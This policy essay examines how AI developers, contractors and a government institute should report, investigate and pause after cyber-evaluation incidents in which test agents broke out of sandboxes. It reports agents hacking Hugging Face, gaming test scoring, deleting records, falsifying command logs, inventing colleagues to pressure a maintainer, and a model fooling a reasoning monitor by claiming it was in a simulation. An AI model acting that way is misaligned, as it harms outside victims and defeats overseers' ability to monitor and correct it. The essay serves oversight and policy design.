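During the tests, neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the environment Irregular had built was connected to the internet. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a good attitude for engineers, but a legal duty needs to define each company's obligations.

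The developer is usually better placed than the contractor to report the breach, because it can examine the model's transcripts and knows which safeguards it removed and whether it is using the same model elsewhere. But the contractor knows how the environment was set up and which other customers have used it. Anthropic told Irregular of its findings on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar breach two days later. A report from Anthropic alone would not necessarily have revealed OpenAI's case.

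The rules could make the developer solely responsible for reporting and let it secure the contractor's help by contract. This is simple, and it gives developers a reason to choose careful contractors. But a small contractor may not want to tell one client about another client's breach, and its contracts may forbid it. A legal duty to warn every affected client would override that reluctance.

EU data protection law divides reporting duties in a workable way. A contractor that handles personal data must tell its client about a breach without undue delay, and the client then normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator. For cyber evaluations, the contractor would also need a fixed deadline, perhaps 24 hours, because the developer's deadline might not start until the contractor reports the incident.

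The SEC declined to exempt incidents on third-party systems from disclosure. According to Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure*, a company must disclose the information available to it but need not make inquiries outside its regular channels of communication with the third party. That limit is too lenient for a hacking test. A developer that tests a model without its filters in a third party's sandbox should arrange access to the network logs beforehand.

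When both companies know of a breach, each should be responsible for making sure a report arrives, but one joint report should satisfy the duty for both. If the law required a report only from the company at fault, the two could spend the first week arguing over who caused the misconfiguration.

### When a government institute runs the test

The developers had much less control in the test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI chose to allow internet access, wrote the instructions, switched off the classifiers and held the logs. Press coverage did not always reflect this. *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (Moon, 2026) put the two companies first in the headline and the institute at the end.

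AISI should have the main duty to report such a case, because it could stop the test and knew what the agents had done. OpenAI learned of the incident on 3 August, six days after AISI detected it. A developer can hardly report an incident within 24 or 72 hours if its tester hasn't told it, so the developer's deadline would have to run from when the tester does.

The right recipient for AISI's report is less obvious. The institute is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and a report that stayed inside that department would be a weak check on the institute. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency, would be a better recipient because it already handles serious attacks and is outside the department. But it is still part of the same government, which has an interest in avoiding embarrassment. Promptly notifying the developers and the people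 the agents had contacted would place some of the evidence outside the government.

Some government tests may use classified methods, and a government could reasonably leave those details out of a public notice. But secrecy is a much weaker reason for not telling an open-source maintainer that a test agent invented the colleagues who were pressing for a change.

Developers would still have a smaller duty. When a tester reports that a model attacked outsiders, the developer should check whether the same model has done so elsewhere and pass on what it finds. If only testers had to report, nobody would compare their separate accounts of the same model.

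### Wrong first accounts and duplicate filings

The main objection to short deadlines is that early accounts are often wrong. Anthropic said its July post reflected its current understanding, and corrected a minor error on 3 August. It made a more important correction, about why its models had kept going, on 9 September, 41 days after the first account.

Most of the errors were in the explanations. The number of organisations, the route to the internet and the fact of the break-ins proved correct. A first notice could therefore be limited to what the company has observed: which system failed, whom the model may have reached and whether the test is still running. On 5 July OpenAI could have accurately reported that its package server had been compromised, but if required to name a cause, it might have blamed a human hacker.

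Incomplete notices can also do harm. Anthropic disclosed only in September that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, and a company that had heard only about stolen data might not have checked for missing data. The remedy is a duty to send corrections to everyone who received the first notice, including affected parties. NIS2's staged reports partly allow for this, since the 72-hour notification updates the early warning.

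Short deadlines also take people away from the emergency. OpenAI's responders spent 5 and 6 July rebuilding the server and blocking the flaw. Under the recitals of NIS2, reproduced in *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*, member states should ensure that reporting does not divert resources from handling the incident. A company of OpenAI's size should be able to send a few lines within 24 hours, but writing a full technical account in that time would be a bad use of the people best able to contain the agents.

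Duplicate filings are a harder problem to solve, and electricity companies already face it. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Companies commenting on CIRCIA made a similar complaint, and Wiley's alert, in the copy on Mondaq, also lists their concern that the proposed definition would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents. Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

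An AI developer could soon have to report to at least as many recipients. A single breach might require reports to California's emergency office, New York's new AI office, the EU's AI Office, CISA and a national cyber authority in each country where the model reached someone's systems. Their deadlines differ, and lawyers would have to work out which ones apply in the same few days that engineers were trying to find out what the model had done.

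A common first notice, accepted by every authority and sent through a single portal, could reduce the work. A developer would fill in one short form, and each authority could ask for whatever else its own law required. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers report through a single platform to both ENISA and a national response team. CISA's new reporting form would need some changes to serve as the common notice. It has questions about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats, which suit an organisation under attack, but a developer would also have to say which model it was testing, which safeguards it had removed and whether the same model was still running elsewhere.

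## Finding out what happened: records, investigators and protection for those who report

Nearly every reporting deadline starts when a company learns of an incident, which gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. If two developers run the same hacking tests in the same faulty environment, one that searches its records and finds a break-in has to tell the victim and the authorities and may have to defend a lawsuit, while one that never checks its records has no duty to report. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but proving that a company avoided the truth on purpose is much harder than proving that it missed a deadline.

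Searching for breaches also takes a lot of resources. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's voluntary search as one that almost no other developer could run. A law could remove the advantage of not knowing about breaches by requiring developers to keep records of their tests and search them, whether or not anyone suspects a breach.

### Flight recorders and routine monitoring

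In aviation, keeping records and searching them are separate jobs. Airliners carry recorders built to survive a crash, and US rules require the flight data recorder to hold at least the last 25 hours. Cockpit voice recorders in the United States long held only two hours. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, nobody switched off the voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the event. Later that year, Congress passed a law requiring 25-hour voice recorders.

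In flight-data monitoring, airlines download data from ordinary flights on which nothing went wrong, and software flags anything outside set limits, such as an approach that was too fast or too steep. The EU requires this for airliners above 27 tonnes. In the United States it is voluntary, and Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulations bar the agency from using data from approved programmes to punish an airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

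*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers retain certain information and give it to investigators on request. It identifies activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the tools an agent used as the most useful. For a cyber evaluation, investigators would also need network logs, the sandbox's settings, a list of the safeguards removed and a copy of the exact model version. The copy matters because Anthropic changed its explanation of its breaches largely after re-running the models.

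Developers would have to keep these records for a long time. Anthropic did not find its January breach until August, so deleting records after six months would have destroyed the evidence. Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories should keep documentation on serious incidents for at least five years, but that does little to preserve the transcript of a test in which nobody has yet noticed an incident.

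Unlike an aircraft, a model can tamper with the record of what it did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the transcripts of the agents behind the Hugging Face breach in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents made the record show a different command from the one they ran. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that hosted it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the board, but cannot rule it out. In October METR, which employs Wijk and Cotra, argued that developers should treat the tools they use to observe models as security-critical infrastructure. At a minimum, developers should store the records where the model under test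 cannot access them.

### Anthropic's searches of its own records

Anthropic first searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Someone reading a random sample would almost certainly have missed them.

Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, so it had AI agents do the search, and they missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth breach. That breach was discovered only when Anthropic was assembling records for METR's outside investigation, which had not yet begun.

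Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two stages. The first flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. In the second, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the same four breaches again and no others of similar or greater severity. A month later, Anthropic disclosed several milder events.

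As far as Anthropic has explained, the July search missed the January transcript because the transcript was in a set that the agents never searched. A duty to search should therefore begin with a complete list of the tests a developer has run, including those in a contractor's environment, and a check of which ones had a connection to the outside.

Finding the four known breaches again also gives limited reassurance that the search would catch others. A search that detects 47% of breaches would find all four about one time in twenty, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. A better check would be to plant realistic fake breaches among the transcripts, without telling whoever designs the search, and count how many the search finds.

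The model under review can also mislead AI reviewers. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation convinced the monitor that nobody was being harmed. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the output of each action without the preceding context, they were much more likely to take it as evidence of a real system. This suggests giving at least one reviewer the actions and network traffic without the reasoning.

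Evaluators also need to search their past evaluations for incidents. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller account. Anthropic's experience is a reason to wait for that account before relying on the initial result.

### Who investigates

Records help only if the person reading them is willing to reach an unwelcome conclusion. The developer will usually investigate first, since it has the data and the engineers. But outsiders have little reason to trust a developer's explanation of its own failures. Anthropic's July account shows how a company can reach a flattering explanation in good faith.

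The NTSB, the US accident board, is the usual model for an independent investigator. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because accidents often raise questions about the department's own rules and inspectors. The board can demand documents and testimony and take charge of wreckage and recorders. It cannot fine anyone or write regulations, but it makes recommendations, and the department must answer those addressed to it within 90 days. Airlines and manufacturers lend their engineers to an investigation, but their lawyers and insurers may not take part. The board alone decides the probable cause.

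Federal law bars using any part of the board's report in a lawsuit for damages over the accident, so that the board can state a cause without deciding who pays. Victims can still sue, and courts admit the factual reports of the board's investigators, so the bar mainly keeps out the board's conclusions. Because the bar applies to suits for damages, it would arguably not have affected California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which seeks court orders, profits and penalties.

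Cybersecurity had a weaker version of this, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Joe Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the next year with members from government and industry. The board could not compel evidence, but in 2024 it published a severe report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service. It judged the intrusion preventable and attributed it partly to the company's inadequate security culture. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies. Because the board had been created by executive order, ending its work did not require an act of Congress.

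For the 2026 breaches, the developers chose their own investigators.

| Investigation | Who chose the investigator | Access | Duration | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB, air accidents | Congress, by law | Can compel documents and testimony | Often a year or more | Publishes its own report |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | US government | Voluntary cooperation | Several months | The government published its reports |
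| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and interviews with nine researchers | Six days on site in three visits | Yes, but OpenAI could redact anything not already public |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Transcripts and staff; from October, roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff have | Eight weeks at first for the breaches, extendable; continuing access from October | Under the October terms, no veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories |

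### The outside review at OpenAI

Wijk and Cotra worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI but used free access to its models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. Their scope excluded the notes and internet access in May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. That left OpenAI as the only judge of why the warnings in May and June had not led it to act sooner.

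Within those limits, the review found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) presented the breach as much larger than people had believed. The attackers belonged to a group of about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were organised, with one agent giving out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. When the investigators picked 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to that agent. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, and less to steal answers.

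The review also improved because the investigators could object. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 (some of them duplicates) from a broader search. The investigators estimate they ended up with a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. An investigator with legal powers could have insisted on the fuller set, but these investigators depended on OpenAI's willingness to provide it, which they describe warmly.

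The investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that took some time to catch. It left a large amount of data out of one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When it summarised an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face repository under an innocent description, it did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model was lying to them but are not confident they would have noticed. A future investigator should at least have the budget to use a model from a different developer.

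They could not easily have done re-runs like Anthropic's on the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted that model and restricted research access to it. These steps were sensible for safety, but a regime would need an exception that lets investigators run a suspended model under close control.

OpenAI's right to redact seems to have done limited harm. OpenAI let the investigators quote only 30 of the more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning in their private report, but they said openly where they thought a redaction mattered. The investigators' need to be invited back is a subtler problem. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, although they stand by their conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March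 2026)*, METR similarly admits that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* praised the investigators but objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The commenter wrote that unless the company volunteered "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", legislators should consider requiring investigations of incidents above a set severity. The criticism of the terms is fair, but a voluntary review within weeks of the breach was still far better than waiting for a law.

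### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR more access over the autumn. Its September agreement on the four breaches gave METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed staff to share confidential information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, model architecture and legally privileged material. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

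METR's previous terms were much weaker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it did neither.

Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have compared the new arrangement to banking, where regulators place supervisors inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies (as METR itself discloses), and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. Gyges wrote this a month before the October terms, which address some of the worry about censorship. METR also announced in August that it had raised commitments of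 about $71 million in six months, so it can presumably hire more staff. The remaining objection, that Anthropic can end the arrangement, is a strong one because banks do not have the power to remove their supervisors.

The eight weeks first agreed for the four breaches would have ended by early November. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report but no findings on the breaches. Anthropic published its own analysis of AISI's July test on 23 October, alongside a report on AISI's website that Anthropic calls independent. AISI is independent of Anthropic, but it designed and ran the test that went wrong, so somebody else should judge AISI's role.

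METR has proposed something closer to a standing system. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants developers to track such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review deep investigations of the worst ones, with the ability to run the models and analyse their training data. A developer could refuse that access unless investigators had a legal power to compel it.

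### Confidential reporting and just culture

Investigators usually arrive after something has gone badly wrong. To learn about smaller failures, aviation authorities rely on the people who made or saw the mistake to report it, and protect them if they do.

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of a crash near Washington in December 1974, when a TWA crew misunderstood an approach instruction and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had survived the same misunderstanding some weeks earlier and had told their own airline, but the warning never reached TWA. The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which had no power over them, took over the programme in 1976 and has run it ever since.

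NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The reporter also gets some protection from punishment. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, it may still record a violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
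- the pilot filed the report within ten days.

EU Regulation 376/2014 makes many reports compulsory and bases its protections on "just culture". This means that employers and states do not punish staff for acts or decisions that fit their training and experience, but do not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Employers may not penalise staff because of a report. States must generally not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches that they learn of only through a report, although national criminal law still applies.

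### Whether the protection should extend to companies

Much of this would transfer well to individual engineers. An engineer who left a sandbox connected to the internet is in about the same position as a pilot who misheard an instruction, and the person who made the mistake often knows the most about it. Anthropic has said it follows a "blameless postmortem culture", which applies the same idea within one company.

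Extending the protection to the developer is much harder to justify. ASRS can keep a pilot anonymous because there are many thousands of pilots, but anyone in the industry would know which developer had filed a report about a swarm of agents attacking another company. A pilot also gains almost nothing from repeating a dangerous mistake, while a developer may get months ahead of its competitors by testing fast and cheaply. If reporting guaranteed immunity, a developer could carry on as before and file a report after each incident.

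Under the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme, airlines that promptly disclose and fix their own violations can avoid a fine. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. It then flew them on more than 1,400 further flights, and the FAA supervisor responsible knew. Two FAA inspectors exposed the arrangement to Congress, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million. A company that wants protection for reporting a failed sandbox should therefore have to stop using it until somebody has checked the repair.

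US environmental law offers a better model for companies than ASRS does. Under its audit policy, the Environmental Protection Agency drops the part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of a violation if the company found the violation through a systematic audit, disclosed it within 21 days and promptly corrected it. The company must still give up any money it saved by breaking the rule. The policy does not cover repeat violations, violations that caused serious actual harm, or violations that the government or an outside plaintiff found first.

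These conditions give fairly sensible results when applied to the 2026 cases. The compromise that OpenAI found on 5 July would probably have qualified, and the promise of leniency might have encouraged an early report. The Hugging Face breach would not have qualified, since the victim detected it and the damage was considerable. Anthropic's four breaches are harder to judge, because the company found them by searching, which the law should encourage, but one of them involved bulk copying of user data and deleted records. A reduced fine seems better there than full immunity or none. Leniency from a regulator should not take away the victims' right to compensation.

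### Whistleblowers and lawsuits

Victims, monitoring systems, evaluators and searches of old records revealed the 2026 breaches, and no whistleblower is known to have done so. But the warning signs that one OpenAI team noticed in May never properly reached the leaders who handled the July response, and a well-used internal reporting channel might have helped. Legal protection would have mattered only if someone had understood the danger and met resistance when trying to report it.

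California's SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. The act also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

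These limits could matter a good deal after a breach like OpenAI's. An engineer who maintains a package server may not count as responsible for safety incidents, and a contractor's staff, such as those at Irregular, are not the developer's employees. California's general whistleblower law covers more people, but it protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. If a breach falls below SB 53's reporting threshold, a developer that keeps quiet about it may not be breaking the act, so an employee has less lawbreaking to report. Lowering the threshold would therefore also protect staff better. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has applied to violations of the AI Act since August 2026, is broader and covers contractors, suppliers' staff and former employees.

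Lawsuits can reveal what employees and voluntary reviews do not. If the figures in the California attorney general's complaint are right, legal pressure uncovered about three times as many losses of control as OpenAI had chosen to publish. A company that expects to be sued must also preserve the relevant records.

But the prospect of a lawsuit affects how a company investigates. OpenAI says that outside lawyers helped run its response and that it hired technical experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist the lawyers. Companies often do this after a breach, partly because legal privilege may then keep the experts' findings out of court, but that protection is uncertain. In a case over a breach at the retailer Target, a court protected most of the material. In 2020, however, a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its data breach,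 reasoning that the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business purposes anyway.

Legal privilege could also weaken METR's position at Anthropic, because Anthropic may redact privileged material. If a developer ran its whole inquiry through its lawyers, much of what an outside investigator most needed to publish might be privileged. A law could prevent this by giving investigators a right to the underlying transcripts, logs and test settings, and keeping only the lawyers' advice private.

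## How OpenAI and Anthropic paused their evaluations

An investigation takes weeks or months, and in the meantime the developer has to decide whether to keep testing. After the 2026 breaches, OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended some of their work without an order from any authority. They decided for themselves which activities to halt and set their own restart conditions, meaning what somebody must show, and to whom, before an activity may resume.

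### Levels of suspension

A developer can stop at five levels:

- one run, meaning a single attempt by a model at a task;
- one benchmark, meaning every run of a particular set of tasks, such as ExploitGym;
- a class of evaluations, such as all hacking tests;
- all use of a model, for any purpose;
- training, so that a model stops acquiring new abilities and habits.

Stopping at a higher level disrupts more work but requires knowing less about what went wrong. Halting one run is enough only if the cause lies in that run. A weakness in a shared server exposes other benchmarks too, and bad behavior learned in training will carry over into every test. The levels overlap somewhat, since a company can stop training a model and keep testing the existing version. It can also withdraw one permission, such as internet access, and let the tests continue.

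### OpenAI's decisions before the breach

OpenAI's earliest known decision was to let a run continue after the 27 June alert about agents scanning the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders found that agents in an ExploitGym evaluation were using the internal package server to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Nobody yet knew that agents had taken administrator control of the server the evening before.

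The response on 5 July was much broader. OpenAI took the server offline and had a rebuilt one running about five and a half hours after opening a security incident. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, after an interruption of two or three days. The interruption may have been a precaution or a result of losing the server.

Another sign of trouble came on 6 July, before that restart, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. It is unclear whether anyone noticed the attempts at the time. Agents got through less than two days later.

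### OpenAI's suspensions after the breach

After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs in progress. On 20 July it blocked the benchmark entirely and initially cut off all outside network access for its research sandboxes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a wider pause, which covered any run in the research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case which jobs on the clusters could resume. It did not clear any cyber evaluations automatically, even lower-risk ones.

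OpenAI took longer to stop the research model behind most of the attack, needing nine days to find every running copy. By 23 July staff had reported that all workloads using that family of models were shut down, and on 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family that it had missed.

OpenAI's August plan therefore included a tool to halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or type of test. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists Control Room, "a new way to track and stop AI workloads", in an entry dated 9 November, 16 weeks after the block on ExploitGym.

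OpenAI needed to stop the tests and clean up the environment as well as suspend the research model. In the 19 July intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, agents running a different internal model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind.

In August OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the two-week pause as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety. OpenAI had previously suspended access to an internal model built for very long tasks after seeing unwanted behaviour, and restored access after adding evaluations and safeguards, according to its July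 post quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*.

The training pause had two triggers, the breach and concerns about Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. On 7 August, the company had also determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Fortune reports that the policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. But if the two-week pause was over when OpenAI announced it on 18 August, as the announcement's wording suggests, it began at least three days before that determination. In that case, the breach or early evidence about Astra must have been enough to start it.

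OpenAI has since described stricter conditions for restarting. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case (a full argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable), but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration for now.

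OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, explains how the company used its strongest models to attack its new containment. The models found ways to escape virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. Such an attack is a far better test of whether training should resume than closing the known flaw, as OpenAI had done in July, provided that the company fixes what the models find before it restarts.

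### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's new procedure for severe alerts makes pausing the default. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying activity. If a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages safety, security and research staff at any hour. They then have 30 minutes to prove that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

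Under the new rule, staff would need a positive reason to continue a run. On 27 June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and OpenAI might not have classed a scan of its internal network as one.

The term "false positive" is another weak point in OpenAI's rule. The alert of 27 June was accurate, but a responder could still dismiss one like it because agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan networks. Human reviewers at Anthropic similarly dismissed some monitor warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives when the warnings were correct. OpenAI's rule would be stronger if responders had to show that the activity was within the test's written scope.

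Speed is another limitation. The alert and the decision can together take an hour, which is short compared with an attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July but long compared with some of its steps. Agents obtained the first confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems three minutes after uploading the file that extracted it. OpenAI is working on automatic termination for cases in which paged staff do not respond, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

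OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the test was favourable because OpenAI had used its investigation to make the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all its training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers followed by human response. The first layer uses probes of a model's internal activity. In August OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

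### Anthropic's halt and restart

Anthropic stopped its tests on weaker evidence than OpenAI had on 27 June. On 23 July, it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it immediately halted all cyber evaluations, a day before it identified any break-in. This was a good decision, but it came about six months after the January breach. Anthropic had kept testing until then because it had not noticed anything wrong.

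According to its 31 August account, Anthropic paused outside tests of pre-release models and briefly paused internal ones. Both had resumed by then, so neither pause lasted more than 39 days. During the pause, Anthropic deployed a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk hacking sandboxes to stronger isolation and searched recent transcripts for escapes.

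The restart depended more on containing the models than on the models behaving better. On 9 September Anthropic reported on a simulated hacking test that had no solution within the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate was about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, still far too high for a test that relies on the model's judgement. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its breaches.

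For several weeks, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, in which models practise tasks. It used the time to build a version of the classifier designed to avoid teaching models to evade it. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed a manual review or an updated classifier. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* notes that the company had previously seen no immediate need for safety pauses as long as it followed its guardrails.

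Anthropic had intervened in training before it knew of any breach. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use as faulty and returned them to use only after repairing them. These steps did not prevent the later breaches, but Anthropic suspects that they prevented worse ones.

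### What Anthropic asks of outside evaluators

Anthropic resumed external testing under a set of practices for every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. In August it said it had asked evaluators to commit to them, and in September it called them requirements. The main ones are:

- The sandbox should have no internet access by default, and evaluators should verify this before every evaluation. The only outside connection should be to the model itself.
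- Before the evaluation, the model should try to escape the sandbox under close human supervision, without internet access, and stop and report if it succeeds.
- Evaluators should confirm that each task is solvable.
- Every prompt should state the permitted targets and actions. It should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", since a claim that there is no access may turn out to be false.
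- A monitor that knows the scope of the test should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model leaves that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run.

Verification before each evaluation would probably have prevented all four breaches in Irregular's environment. Checking that tasks are solvable addresses a problem that both OpenAI and AISI had. For tests that need the internet, Anthropic plans to work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes outside its scope. This is reasonable but leaves much to negotiation. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

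These practices cover only cyber evaluations, which proved too narrow. The task that produced the false police tip used live web pages but was not a hacking test. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations generally in October. The tests continued without that access. The restriction does not cover everyday internal use of Claude, where some of the incidents Anthropic disclosed that month had occurred.

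### The decisions compared

| Decision | Trigger | Scope | Who decided | Length | Restart conditions | Outside check on restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 27 June | Alert about network scanning | None; the run continued | On-call staff | None | None | None |
| OpenAI, 5 July | Server outage and signs of a compromise | A shared server; cyber evaluations | Incident responders | Two or three days | Rebuilt server, known flaw blocked, shared login removed | None known |
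| OpenAI, 20 July | Alert of 19 July, then the link to Hugging Face | One benchmark; many tool-using runs | OpenAI | Varied by workload | Case-by-case review under tighter controls | None known |
| OpenAI, 23 to 29 July | The research model's role in the breach | All use and training of one model family | OpenAI | Indefinite | Case-by-case review | None known |
| OpenAI, training pause disclosed in August | The breach and Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | OpenAI | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Hardened systems and wider monitoring; evidence of alignment for the largest run | None known |
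| Anthropic, 23 July | Transcripts suggesting internet access | All cyber evaluations | Anthropic | At most 39 days | Blocking classifier, stronger isolation, practices for evaluators | None known |
| Anthropic, training pause after the July disclosures | The breaches | Higher-risk training environments | Anthropic | Several weeks; longer for some | Adapted classifier; manual review for some | None known |
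| Anthropic, October | Unintended actions on real websites | Live web access in internal evaluations | Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | None known |

### Why OpenAI missed the early signals

OpenAI attributes the missed signals largely to incomplete monitoring and to poor communication between the team that noticed them in May and the leaders who handled the July incident. Its monitors of models' reasoning mostly covered internal coding and major training runs, and did not run on the hacking tests. OpenAI also says the agents' behaviour did not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so recognising it could require specialists from several teams.

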